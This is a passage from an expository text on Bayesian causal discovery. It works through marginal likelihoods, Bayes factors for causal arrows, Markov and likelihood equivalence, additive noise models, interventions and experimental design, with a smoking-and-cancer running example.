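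The regime indicator also offers a position between Huber's and Hitchcock's. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) treats it as a parameter rather than a random variable. Every probability is conditional on some regime, but the regimes themselves have no probabilities. An agent can therefore condition on forced smoking without assigning a credence to anyone being forced to smoke.

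All of these formulations can give 0.176 if the agent holds the graph fixed, but they differ in what else the agent must have credences about. If an intervention is an event like any other, the agent needs a credence that it will happen and must decide whether its happening is evidence about the gene or the graph. If the intervention is an operation or a parameter, the agent doesn't have to do either.

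## How do observations make a graph more or less probable?

Once an agent has a joint distribution over graphs, parameters and worlds, it can learn about causes by applying Bayes' rule. For two rival graphs, the rule is:

P(graph 1 | data) / P(graph 2 | data) = [P(data | graph 1) / P(data | graph 2)] × [P(graph 1) / P(graph 2)]

The ratio in the first pair of brackets is the Bayes factor, which is all that the data contribute. The ratio in the second pair comes from what the agent believed beforehand. When the agent met the smoking carrier, it could read the Bayes factor off the table (1.6 in favour of the gene hypothesis) because it was sure of the risks under each hypothesis. An agent that doesn't know the risks must first work out how probable the data are under each graph, allowing for the many values the graph's parameters could have.

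### Averaging instead of fitting

An agent that judges each graph by how probable the data are under the graph's best-fitting parameter values never has a reason to leave an arrow out. Adding an arrow can never make the best fit worse, because the agent can always set the new arrow's effect to zero.

The laws of probability require an average instead:

P(data | graph) = ∫ P(data | θ, graph) × p(θ | graph) dθ

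Here θ stands for all the graph's parameters, and p(θ | graph) is the agent's prior density over them. The result is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the graph, averaged over its unknown parameters. A graph has a high marginal likelihood only if data like these would be likely under a good share of the parameter values the agent considered plausible beforehand.

Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (1995), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, point out that a graph's marginal likelihood also measures how well the graph predicts each case from the earlier ones. It equals the probability of the first case, times the probability of the second case given the first, and so on. They liken this to cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it.

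### The closed form for yes-or-no variables

The integral is often hard to compute, but *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data* (Cooper and Herskovits, 1992) gives conditions under which it reduces to a product of factorials. Each variable must have a finite number of possible values, the cases must be independent given the graph and its parameters, and no values may be missing. The agent must consider all parameter values equally likely before seeing the data.

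If n people share one unknown risk of cancer, and every risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then the number who get cancer is equally likely to be any total from 0 to n, so each total has probability 1/(n + 1). This is because the situation is equivalent to drawing n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. One number is the risk, and each of the others belongs to a person, who gets cancer if their number is below the risk. The risk is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 numbers. If it is the lowest, nobody gets cancer; if it is the second lowest, one person does; and if it is the highest, all n do.

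If a people have cancer and b do not, this total can arise in n!/(a! b!) different orders, all equally likely. Dividing by the number of orders gives the probability of the particular sequence that the agent observed:

∫ θᵃ (1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

A graph has one parameter for each variable and each combination of values of that variable's direct causes. It therefore contributes one factor of this kind for each, and its marginal likelihood is their product:

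P(data | graph) = ∏ a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

In each factor, a is the number of cases with that combination of causes in which the variable is 1, and b is the number in which it is 0. For a variable with r possible values, the factor becomes (r − 1)! N₁! … Nᵣ! / (N + r − 1)!, where N₁ to Nᵣ are the numbers of those cases with each value and N is their sum.

Cooper and Herskovits try the formula on ten invented cases of a machine fault and two symptoms. One graph is a chain (fault → first symptom → second symptom), and in the other the fault causes both symptoms directly. The graphs differ only in what causes the second symptom, so the other factors cancel. The second symptom is present in all five cases with the first symptom and in one of the five without it, which gives the chain a factor of 1/6 × 1/30 = 1/180. It is present in four of the five cases with the fault and two of the five without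 it, which gives the rival graph 1/30 × 1/60 = 1/1800. The Bayes factor is 10 in favour of the chain, the graph Cooper and Herskovits used to simulate the data.

### Ten smokers and ten non-smokers

Suppose an agent observes that seven of ten smokers and two of ten non-smokers have cancer. (These rates are far higher than in the running example so that a small table can be informative.) The agent compares the graph S → C with a graph that has no arrow between S and C.

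Both graphs contain the same factor for smoking, which cancels. With the arrow, smokers and non-smokers have separate risks:

- Smokers: 7! 3! / 11! = 1/1320
- Non-smokers: 2! 8! / 11! = 1/495

The score with the arrow is therefore 1/(1320 × 495) = 1/653,400. Without the arrow, all twenty people share one risk, and nine of them have cancer, so the score is 9! 11! / 21! = 1/(21 × 167,960) = 1/3,527,160. The Bayes factor is 3,527,160 / 653,400, or about 5.4 in favour of the arrow. If the agent started with equal credence in the two graphs, its credence in the arrow rises to 0.84.

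This is evidence that smoking and cancer are connected, but it doesn't favor the direct hypothesis over the gene hypothesis, which also predicts a correlation. The agent can't use the closed form to score the gene hypothesis on this table, because nobody recorded the gene. It would have to add up the scores for each of the more than a million ways the gene could be distributed among the twenty people.

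Heckerman's *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* works through an example small enough to make the sum manageable. In both graphs, an unobserved gene predisposes people to heart disease and lung disease, but only one graph has an arrow from heart disease to lung disease. The data are two patients who each have both diseases. There are four possible combinations of the two patients carrying or lacking the gene, and summing over them moves the graphs from equal probability to 0.51 and 0.49.

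### The price of an extra arrow

Now suppose that five of the ten smokers and four of the ten non-smokers have cancer. The total is still nine, so the score without the arrow stays the same. The score with the arrow falls to 1/2772 × 1/2310, or 1/6,403,320.

| Cancer in smokers and non-smokers | Score with arrow | Score without arrow | Bayes factor for the arrow | Ratio of best fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
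| 7 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 1/653,400 | 1/3,527,160 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| 5 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 1/6,403,320 | 1/3,527,160 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The last column compares the graphs at their best-fitting parameters. The graph with the arrow fits better on this measure even in the second row, where the rates are nearly equal, but the marginal likelihood there is 1.8 times as high for the graph without the arrow.

This result doesn't require a separate penalty for complexity. Each graph's probabilities must add up to 1, so a graph that gives more probability to large differences between the counts has less left for small ones. With the arrow and uniform priors, each of the 121 possible pairs of counts (from 0 and 0 to 10 and 10) has probability 1/121. Without the arrow, pairs of similar counts are more probable than pairs of very different ones. The 49 pairs in which the counts differ by two or less have a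 total probability of 0.84 without the arrow, but only 0.40 with it. In this design, the graph without the arrow scores higher on all 49 of those pairs and lower on all the others.

The same penalty applies to James Currie's fever patients, for whom Cheng's measure gave cold water the greatest possible strength. With uniform priors, their recoveries (7 of 7 treated, 7 of 9 untreated) give a Bayes factor for an arrow from cold water to recovery of (17 × 120) / (8 × 360), or about 0.71, so the data slightly favour the view that cold water did nothing.

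The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common approximation for large samples. It takes the logarithm of the best fit and subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) notes that this approximates the log marginal likelihood for Gaussian models without hidden variables, but that hidden variables complicate it. The arrow from smoking to cancer adds one parameter, so in a sample of twenty the BIC divides the ratio of best fits by √20. That gives 3.2 for the first table, where the exact answer is 5.4. The BIC ignores terms, including the details of the prior, that stop mattering only in larger samples.

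### Which way the arrow points

The agent can also score the reverse graph, C → S, on which cancer causes smoking. The factor for cancer is now 1/3,527,160. Of the nine people with cancer, seven smoke, which contributes 1/360. Of the eleven without cancer, three smoke, which contributes 1/1980. For S → C, the agent must now include the factor for smoking, 10! 10! / 21! = 1/3,879,876, because it no longer cancels. The ratio of the two scores is:

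P(data | S → C) / P(data | C → S) = (3,527,160 × 360 × 1980) / (3,879,876 × 1320 × 495) ≈ 0.99

So the table very slightly favours the view that cancer causes smoking. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, and they can produce exactly the same frequencies of smoking and cancer, so the preference must come from the priors. Most of the factorials cancel, and the ratio simplifies to:

(number with cancer + 1) × (number without + 1) / [(number of smokers + 1) × (number of non-smokers + 1)]

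For this table the ratio is (10 × 12) / (11 × 11) = 120/121. It depends only on how common smoking and cancer each are, not on whether they go together. The ratio can be much further from 1. With the running example's frequencies, 500 people in a sample of 1,000 smoke and 140 have cancer. The uniform priors would favour cancer as the cause by about two to one, even if smoking and cancer were unrelated.

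The preference arises because the uniform prior applies to different quantities on each graph. On S → C, the share of people who smoke is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate of cancer is a weighted average of the risks for smokers and non-smokers, which are each uniformly distributed, so it is more likely to be near the middle. On C → S, the overall rate of cancer is uniform, and the share of smokers is more likely to be near the middle. An agent that adopts both priors has therefore assumed that causes are more likely than effects to be very rare or very common.

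### Making equivalent graphs score equally

Heckerman and colleagues remove the preference by requiring that graphs implying the same independences give every possible dataset the same marginal likelihood, a condition they call likelihood equivalence. They also assume that a graph's parameters are independent of one another, and that a variable with the same direct causes in two graphs has the same prior over its parameters in both. If every graph with all possible arrows also has nonzero prior probability, and the prior densities are positive everywhere, the agent only has to choose a probability distribution for the next case and an equivalent sample size, which is the number of earlier cases its confidence is worth. These two choices determine the parameter priors for every graph.

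Suppose the agent's prior knowledge is worth four imaginary people, one for each combination of smoking and cancer. On S → C, there are two imaginary smokers and two imaginary non-smokers, so the prior for the share of smokers peaks at one half, with density 6θ(1 − θ). Each group contains one imaginary person with cancer and one without, so the priors for the two cancer risks remain uniform. On C → S, the prior for the overall rate of cancer has the peak instead. The first table now gives both directions the same score:

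3! × 7! × 3! × 2! × 8! / 23!

The change also lowers the Bayes factor for an arrow over no arrow from 5.4 to 3.8, because the graph without an arrow must now use the peaked prior for the rate of cancer, which suits a rate of nine in twenty. Such a small table doesn't support a precise figure, because reasonable priors can differ this much.

*How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) says that only two Bayesian scores give equivalent graphs the same value. One is Heckerman and colleagues' score for categorical variables, and the other is its counterpart for linear models with Gaussian noise.

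If a graph represents only independences, S → C and C → S are the same hypothesis, so they must get the same score. Heckerman and colleagues stress that this argument fails for causal graphs. The two graphs then make different causal claims, at most one of which is true, so an agent could reasonably expect different data under each. For causal graphs, likelihood equivalence is an assumption about the agent's prior knowledge. It holds if that knowledge is equivalent to having started in complete ignorance and then seen only observational data.

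Heckerman shows how a single experiment ends the equality. Suppose an experimenter forces a person to smoke, who then develops cancer. If smoking causes cancer (S → C), the result raises the agent's estimate of smokers' cancer risk and leaves its estimate of how many people smoke unchanged. If cancer causes smoking (C → S), forcing someone to smoke can't affect cancer, so the result raises the agent's estimate of the overall cancer rate. The agent now has different beliefs about the population under the two graphs, so later observations can favour one of them.

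Equal scores are also less reasonable in familiar fields. Heckerman gives the example of a doctor who isn't sure which of two diseases causes the other, but has definite ideas about how each could do so. Heckerman and colleagues add that a single equivalent sample size is too crude for someone who knows one part of a subject much better than another.

Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, use the difference between the two directions as evidence. They assume that a cause's distribution carries no information about the mechanism that produces its effect, so the agent's priors for the two should be independent. Rewriting such a prior in the reverse direction usually destroys the independence, as it does for uniform priors on smoking and cancer. The two graphs then give different probabilities to the same data, even if both could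 fit it perfectly. Dhir and colleagues accept that this method will sometimes choose the wrong direction, and they assume there are no hidden common causes.

For two yes-or-no variables, their argument helps an agent little, because it depends entirely on whether the agent expects causes to have more extreme frequencies than effects, and few people would have a considered view on that. Measurements on a continuous scale contain more information, such as the shape of the curve relating the two variables. Dhir and colleagues used a flexible model for such data and report good results across a wide range of benchmark datasets, while competing methods did well mainly where their own stricter assumptions held. An agent that insists on scoring both directions equally may therefore be ignoring evidence, but it can use that evidence only if it has good reason for its priors.

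### How fast the posterior settles

As data accumulate, the posterior, the agent's credence given the evidence, usually concentrates on the graphs that can reproduce the true frequencies without unnecessary parameters. It may not settle on a single graph. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that any guarantee of convergence has to refer to the class of graphs that cannot be distinguished under the assumed model. With likelihood equivalence, no amount of observation changes the odds between S → C and C → S.

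Evidence for a real arrow accumulates much faster than evidence against a spurious one. Suppose the priors are uniform and the samples match the running example's frequencies exactly. With 100 people, 10 of 50 smokers and 4 of 50 non-smokers have cancer, and the Bayes factor for an arrow is 0.73, which is slight evidence against the arrow even though it is real. With 1,000 people at the same rates, the Bayes factor is about 236,000. But if the cancer rate is 14% in both groups, the Bayes factor against the arrow is only about 18 with 1,000 people and about 180 with 100,000.

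*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) shows that, in linear models with two variables, when an arrow is real, the logarithm of the Bayes factor favoring the graph with the arrow over the graph without it grows in proportion to the sample size. The rate of growth is the relative entropy, which measures how far the true distribution is from the closest one that the graph without the arrow can produce.

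Lungu, Shaska and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian causal discovery*, prove a result about how quickly posterior probability concentrates on the true graph as the sample size n grows. In their model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and the noise has the same known variance for every variable. Because of this shared variance, the direction of every arrow can be identified from observational data alone. If the true graph has every arrow it can have without creating a cycle, its posterior probability approaches 1 exponentially fast. Otherwise, the probability left on the wrong graphs shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

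The difference comes from rivals that contain the whole true graph plus one unnecessary arrow. Such a rival can fit the data just as well if the extra arrow's weight is tiny, so only the penalty for the extra parameter makes it less probable than the true graph. When Lungu and colleagues fixed every arrow's weight at 1, an unnecessary arrow could no longer have a negligible effect, and convergence was exponential for every graph. In simulations with three variables, they used 50,000 observations to show fast convergence and 15 million to show slow convergence.

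An agent should therefore expect to remain unsure about weak arrows long after it is confident of strong ones. In the example with equal rates, equal initial credences and 1,000 people, it would still give the spurious arrow a credence of about 0.05.

### Graphs alone, or graphs with their parameters

The posterior over graphs is only part of what the agent has learned. Its full state is a joint posterior:

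P(graph, θ | data) = P(graph | data) × p(θ | graph, data)

To predict whether the next smoker will have cancer, the agent needs both factors. After the first table, with uniform priors and equal initial credence in the two graphs, it has credence 0.84 in the arrow. If the arrow exists, the expected risk is 8/12 for smokers and 3/12 for non-smokers. If not, it is 10/22 for everyone. Averaging over the graphs gives a prediction of 0.63 for the next smoker and 0.28 for the next non-smoker. These predictions are closer together than the observed rates of 0.70 and 0.20.

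To get the posterior over graphs from the joint posterior, the agent must integrate over the parameters rather than pick the highest point. With uniform priors and equal credence in the graphs, the highest point is the best fit. For the second table, the graph with the arrow has the best fit, by a factor of 1.1. But its posterior probability is only 0.36, because it fits well only in a small region of its parameter space. Picking the most probable combination of graph and parameters would bring back the bias towards extra arrows that averaging removed.

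The agent can also use the posterior over graphs to answer a narrower question, such as whether two variables are directly linked, by adding up the probabilities of the graphs that link them. Lungu and colleagues prove that, in their model, a rule based on this sum misses the fewest real links for any given rate of false alarms.

In most realistic models, neither factor of the joint posterior has a closed form. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) points out that the marginal likelihood is the constant that makes the posterior over a graph's mechanisms add up to 1, so an error about the mechanisms can become an error about the graph. In *Moment Matters*, Chikahara (2026) observes that computing the integral exactly requires restrictive models, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise, which can mislead if their assumptions are false. Chikahara therefore uses a more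 flexible model and approximates the posterior over graphs. An agent that uses this method has to trust the approximation as well as the priors.

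## What can observation never settle, and what do experiments add?

More data normally sharpen an agent's posterior, but no amount of observation can separate some hypotheses. The two smoking hypotheses are an example if nobody measures the gene, because they give the same probability to every combination of smoking and cancer:

| Person | Direct hypothesis | Gene hypothesis (carriers + others) |
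|---|---|---|
| Smoker, cancer | 0.10 | 0.096 + 0.004 = 0.10 |
| Smoker, no cancer | 0.40 | 0.304 + 0.096 = 0.40 |
| Non-smoker, cancer | 0.04 | 0.024 + 0.016 = 0.04 |
| Non-smoker, no cancer | 0.46 | 0.076 + 0.384 = 0.46 |

Each person the agent observes contributes a Bayes factor of exactly 1, so its credence in the direct hypothesis stays at 0.6 even after it has observed a million people.

The tie holds for any table of smoking and cancer, because some gene hypothesis will always reproduce the table. In the simplest one, all carriers smoke and nobody else does, carriers get cancer at the smokers' rate, and everyone else gets it at the non-smokers' rate. An agent that was unsure of the parameters might still come to favor one hypothesis as data came in, but that preference would come from its priors over the parameters.

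### Markov equivalence

When the agent observes only smoking and cancer, the direct graph and the gene graph are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences among the observed variables. In this case, neither graph implies any.

If the agent observes every variable in two graphs, it can tell whether they are equivalent from their arrows alone. Two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders (Verma and Pearl, 1990, *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*). A collider here is a variable with arrows from two others that are not themselves joined. For example, a lawn is a collider if rain and a sprinkler each wet it and are otherwise unconnected. Rain and the sprinkler are then independent, but they become correlated once the agent knows that the lawn is wet. If the two arrows are arranged any other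 way, the outer variables are correlated until the agent learns the value of the middle one. Because of this difference, observation can settle the direction of some arrows.

Even then, the agent has to assume that effects don't cancel out. Suppose exercise increases appetite, appetite increases weight, and exercise also reduces weight directly by exactly the amount that the extra appetite adds. Exercise and weight are then uncorrelated. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) shows that a graph of this shape can produce exactly the same data as one in which the first and last variables are unconnected and both affect the middle one. An agent with a smooth prior over the strengths of the effects assigns probability zero to exact cancellation, so it will come to favour the simpler graph, in which exercise has no effect on weight. If the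 effects cancel because the body regulates weight, the agent will be confident in the wrong graph.

### An effect of either 0 or bc

Equivalent graphs can disagree about whether an effect exists. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* uses three variables with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise:

X = noise, Y = bX + noise, W = cY + noise

Let X be hours of exercise, Y a mood score and W minutes of sleep. Suppose that each extra hour of exercise goes with 2 more points of mood (b = 2), and each extra point of mood with 6 more minutes of sleep (c = 6). Three graphs fit these data equally well:

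- Exercise → mood → sleep: an extra hour of exercise adds bc = 12 minutes of sleep.
- Exercise ← mood → sleep: exercise has no effect on sleep.
- Exercise ← mood ← sleep: exercise has no effect on sleep.

All three imply that exercise and sleep are independent given the person's mood, and imply no other independence. If the agent gives the three equal credence, it expects an extra hour of exercise to add 4 minutes of sleep, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 minutes. More observations would make the figure of 12 more precise but leave the expectation at 4 and the standard deviation at about 5.7.

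A hidden common cause makes the effect harder to determine. If free time increases exercise and improves mood, it accounts for part of the observed link between them, so the true effect of exercise on sleep may be neither 0 nor 12. Exercise and sleep are still independent given mood, so the agent can't detect the hidden cause from that independence.

### Breaking the tie without an experiment

In the smoking case, the simplest remedy is to measure the gene. A person "matches" if they either carry the gene and smoke or do neither. Half of people match if the direct hypothesis is true, and 80% match if the gene hypothesis is true. If the agent tests twenty people and sixteen match, the Bayes factor is 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 in favour of the gene hypothesis, and the agent's credence in the direct hypothesis falls from 0.60 to 0.03. If only ten match, that credence rises from 0.60 to 0.99.

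That works because the gene hypothesis specifies a particular gene and the agent considers only two hypotheses. If the gene hypothesis were only that some gene was responsible, ruling out one gene would leave the others possible. And even if the gene were correlated with smoking, smoking might also cause cancer. To check, the agent would have to compare cancer rates between carriers who smoke and carriers who don't. The gene hypothesis predicts a rate of 0.24 for both groups.

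Time order can settle the direction of an arrow. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out that without information about time, independence tests can't orient a single pair of variables. If people start to smoke decades before they get cancer, cancer didn't make them smoke, unless an early, undetected stage of the disease did. In the exercise example, measuring exercise in the morning, mood at noon and sleep at night would leave only the first of the three graphs. But time order can't separate the direct hypothesis from the gene hypothesis, because people's genes come before both smoking and cancer. The agent must also use the order in which things happened, not the order in which it found out about them. A doctor often learns that a patient has cancer before learning that the patient smokes.

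### Assumptions about the form of the mechanism

An agent can also break a tie by assuming something about how causes produce their effects. In an additive noise model, each effect is a function of its direct causes plus a background term that is independent of them:

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X

Suppose a plant gets 1, 2 or 3 litres of water a week, each equally often. It grows one centimetre per litre, plus either 0 or 1 extra centimetre with equal probability. The extra growth has the same distribution however much water the plant got, so an additive noise model fits in the direction from water to growth.

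The reverse model makes water a function of growth plus independent noise. The noise must be zero for plants that grew 1 cm, which all got 1 litre, but not for plants that grew 2 cm, which got 1 or 2 litres. The amount of noise therefore depends on growth, whatever function is chosen. If the agent is sure that the mechanism has additive noise, it can conclude from observation alone that growth doesn't cause water.

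With real data, Peters and colleagues fit a curve in each direction and test whether the errors are independent of the supposed cause. A curve fitted in the wrong direction can predict well and still leave errors whose spread depends on the supposed cause, so good predictions don't establish the direction. The right direction can also fail the test if its curve is fitted badly.

The method fails if the relationship is linear and everything is Gaussian. Suppose X and N are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and Y = X + N. Then:

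X = ½Y + M, where M = ½X − ½N

The covariance of M and Y is ½ − ½ = 0. Gaussian variables of this kind are independent if they are uncorrelated, so M is independent of Y and the reverse model is as good as the forward one. If X and N had any other distribution, M and Y would still be uncorrelated but not independent, because both contain X and N. Peters and colleagues report that a linear model with independent noise is reversible only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. A few models with curved relationships are also reversible, but only if the curve, the noise and the distribution of the cause match precisely.

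Exact exceptions are therefore rare. Near-exceptions are a more practical worry, because data that are nearly linear and nearly Gaussian contain little information about direction. Lungu and colleagues could identify every arrow's direction because they assumed equal noise variance, but whether that assumption holds can depend on the units of measurement. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms, for example, multiplies its variance by a million.

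Some assumptions let an agent infer causal direction from differences between populations. Suppose that Y rises by 1 for each unit of X in one region and by 2 in another, and that X and the noise in Y are Gaussian with variance 1 in both. An agent that fits the reverse model, in which Y causes X, finds a noise variance of 0.5 in the first region and 0.2 in the second. If it is convinced that the strength of an effect can vary between regions but the noise variance can't, it can reject the reverse model, even though both directions fit the data equally well within each region.

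The agent doesn't have to be certain of such an assumption. Suppose it has equal credence in the two directions and thinks additive noise is as likely as not in either direction. Without additive noise, it considers the data equally probable in both directions. If the data rule out the reverse additive model and are ten times as probable under the forward additive model as without additive noise, its credence in the forward direction rises from 0.50 to 11/12, or about 0.92. Its credence in additive noise also rises, because the data fit the forward additive model when they could easily have failed to.

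None of this helps much in the smoking example. With yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted mechanism can reproduce any table in either direction, and some of the useful restrictions stop helping. The additive noise results also assume there is no hidden common cause, which is the point in dispute. If the gene hypothesis is true and the agent's graphs contain only smoking and cancer, none of those graphs predicts both the observed correlation and the results of interventions.

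### Updating on an experiment

An experiment changes the probability of the data under each graph. To calculate it, we remove the arrows into the variable that the experimenter set and leave out that variable's own factor. If nobody records the gene, the gene hypothesis predicts a cancer rate of 0.14 both for people forced to smoke and for people forced to abstain, while the direct hypothesis still predicts 0.20 for smokers and 0.08 for abstainers.

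Suppose that an experimenter assigns 200 people at random, and that 20 of 100 forced smokers and 8 of 100 forced abstainers get cancer. The Bayes factor for the direct hypothesis is:

(0.20²⁰ × 0.80⁸⁰ × 0.08⁸ × 0.92⁹²) / (0.14²⁸ × 0.86¹⁷²) ≈ 22

The prior odds were 0.6 to 0.4, so the agent's credence in the direct hypothesis rises to 0.97. If 14 people in each group had developed cancer, the Bayes factor would have been about 26 against the direct hypothesis, and the credence would have fallen to 0.05. If the 200 people had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, the same results would have left the credence at 0.60.

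The agent learns this much from the trial only because it already knows the rates each hypothesis predicts. If the agent had instead started with uniform priors over the rates, it would have compared a model with separate rates for the two groups against a model with one shared rate. The same trial would then have given a Bayes factor of only about 2.4 and raised its credence to 0.78. Observation can't decide between the hypotheses, but it can show what each one predicts, which makes a later experiment more decisive.

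Experimental and observational cases can go into the same score. *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data* (2013) finds that the closed-form score for observational data needs only a change in how cases are counted. In Heckerman's example, a person forced to smoke counts towards the cancer rate among smokers but not towards the share of people who smoke.

Many real experiments only push people towards a choice. Suppose a campaign in randomly chosen towns halves each person's chance of smoking, whether or not they carry the gene. The arrow from the gene to smoking then stays in the graph, but the gene's effect on smoking is weaker. The overall cancer rate in those towns would fall from 0.14 to 0.11 under the direct hypothesis and stay at 0.14 under the gene hypothesis. The agent has to compare whole towns, because within a campaign town the remaining smokers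 would have a higher cancer rate than the non-smokers under either hypothesis.

An experiment can also fail to separate the graphs that matter. If someone randomised exercise in the earlier example, a change in sleep would show that the first graph was right. No change would leave the other two tied, because in both of them mood affects exercise and exercise affects nothing. Randomising mood would separate all three. Only sleep would respond in the first graph, both sleep and exercise in the second, and only exercise in the third. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that equivalent graphs stay tied after an experiment if they agree on every arrow between a variable the experimenter set and one left alone. But it may not be obvious how to randomise mood. Peters and colleagues doubt that people would agree on how to randomise tolerance, a trait that raises similar problems.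 An agent that never tries an action may also never test its beliefs about that action.

### Ortega's two lights

In *Bayesian Causal Induction*, Ortega (2011) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a box that has a green light and a red light. Each light is on half the time, and they match three times out of four. Either green causes red or red causes green, and an agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. The agent can use a switch to turn the green light on or off, or leave the light alone.

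Suppose the agent leaves the switch alone and sees both lights on. This has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 on either hypothesis, so the agent's credence stays at 1/2. Now suppose it turns the green light on, and the red light comes on too. If green causes red, the probability of this was 3/4. If red causes green, forcing the green light can't affect the red one, so the probability was 1/2. The agent's credence that green causes red becomes:

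(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5

If the red light had stayed off, the agent's credence would have fallen to 1/3. A single trial is weak evidence, but if the agent turned the green light on 24 times and the red light came on in 18 of those trials, its credence would reach 0.96.

Ortega represents the problem as a probability tree whose first fork is the causal hypothesis. One branch settles the green light and then the red one, and the other settles them in the opposite order. To represent an intervention on the green light, the agent finds every fork that settles that light and gives all the probability to the chosen value. Ortega uses a tree because it lets the hypothesis be a random variable like any other, whereas in an ordinary causal graph it would have to be a variable that controls the arrows themselves. A tree can also represent cases where one variable's value determines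 which way the arrow between two others points, which a single causal graph can't do.

Ortega connects a second box, with a green spinner and a red spinner, and assumes that the same colour is the cause in both boxes. The experiment on the lights then also raises the agent's credence that the green spinner controls the red one to 3/5, though nobody has touched the spinners. If the agent had considered all four combinations equally likely, it would have learned nothing about the spinners from the lights. If it were 80% sure that the same colour was the cause in both boxes, its credence would rise to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. What an agent can generalise from an experiment therefore depends on how probable it considered each combination of hypotheses beforehand.

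### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can work out how much it expects to learn from an experiment before running it. A common measure is the expected fall in the entropy of its credences:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces the use of expected information in designing experiments to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work, and its use in choosing interventions on causal graphs to two 2001 papers. It applies the same measure to questions that ask a human expert whether one variable causes another.

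In the running example, the agent starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty. For each possible result, it calculates the entropy that it would have left, then averages over the results according to how likely it thinks they are. This is what it can expect from one more person:

| What the agent does with one more person | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Observe whether they smoke and whether they get cancer | 0 |
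| Force them to smoke and see whether they get cancer | 0.0044 |
| Force them to abstain and see whether they get cancer | 0.0065 |
| Test for the gene and ask whether they smoke | 0.069 |

The gene test gives more than ten times as much information as either experiment, and it doesn't require anyone to smoke. If the agent does run an experiment, it learns more from an abstainer than from a smoker, because 0.08 is proportionally further from 0.14 than 0.20 is. These figures assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the agent thought it plausible that the gene encourages smoking and smoking also causes cancer, it would value the gene test less and the experiments more.

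For two variables that might cause each other, *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention* (Herlau, 2022) measures how far an intervention is expected to shift the odds towards the true direction. This depends on how much P(y | x) differs from P(y). If setting X to some value would barely change the predicted distribution of Y, the result provides little evidence about the direction, however common that value is. In simulations with randomly generated problems, choosing the most promising intervention gave about twice as much evidence as choosing at random. Herlau warns that the estimates are unstable for rare outcomes. If an agent underestimates the probability of a rare event and then sees one, it can become far too confident.

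Herlau (2022), in *Active learning of causal probability trees*, tested the method on 108 small datasets of real causes and effects, with simulated interventions. Starting from 50 observations, the method needed an average of about 19 interventions to assign 95% probability to the correct causal direction, compared with 31 when interventions were chosen at random. Starting from 200 observations, the averages were 15 and 26. Runs that never reached 95% counted as 40 interventions, so the averages understate how many the hardest cases would need.

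After each experiment, the posterior becomes the prior for choosing the next one, as in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025). *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) distinguishes designs of this kind, which are meant to learn as much as possible on a fixed budget, from designs that guarantee an answer with as few resources as possible. The guarantee is useful if every arrow matters. An agent that only wants to know whether smoking causes cancer can do better by skipping experiments that would settle other arrows.

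### What perfect experiments leave open

Suppose trials large enough to leave no doubt show that 20% of people would get cancer if everyone smoked, and 8% would if nobody did. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that a smoker who has cancer would have avoided it if they hadn't smoked. The trials don't determine this probability, just as the two risks from asbestos didn't determine it for Ted.

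*Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, an exchange on an online forum, treats a mechanism between two yes-or-no variables as a random mix of four functions. Here these correspond to four kinds of people, and different mixes of them produce the same trial results:

| Share of people who would get cancer | Smoking never protects | Separate chances | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not they smoked | 8% | 1.6% | 0% |
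| Only if they smoked | 12% | 18.4% | 20% |
| Only if they did not smoke | 0% | 6.4% | 8% |
| Neither way | 80% | 73.6% | 72% |
| Probability that a smoker with cancer would have escaped it | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The first column divides people into the groups from the earlier account of settings, which gives a probability of 12/20, or 0.60. The second column assumes that whether a person would get cancer as a smoker is independent of whether they would get it as a non-smoker, which gives 18.4/20, or 0.92. No trial can tell these mechanisms apart, because nobody can both smoke and abstain over the same life.

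Tian and Pearl prove that without further assumptions the probability can be anything from 0.60 to 1. The lower limit is 1 minus the ratio of the two risks (0.08/0.20). Courts have often held an exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk, which guarantees a probability above one half as long as the risks are free of confounding. The rule is conservative because the true probability may be much higher. A trial that finds no difference leaves similar uncertainty. If 14% of people got cancer in both groups, smoking might affect nobody, or might cause cancer in some people and prevent it in equally many others.

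Other data can narrow the range. Suppose that, in a survey, half of people choose to smoke and the cancer rate among the rest is 0.16. Half of the trial's abstainers would have abstained anyway, and a rate of 0.16 in that half accounts for the whole group's rate of 0.08. The other half, who would have smoked by choice, must therefore have had no cancer. So everyone who smokes by choice and gets cancer would have avoided it by abstaining, and the probability is exactly 1. Showing this requires both the trial and the survey.

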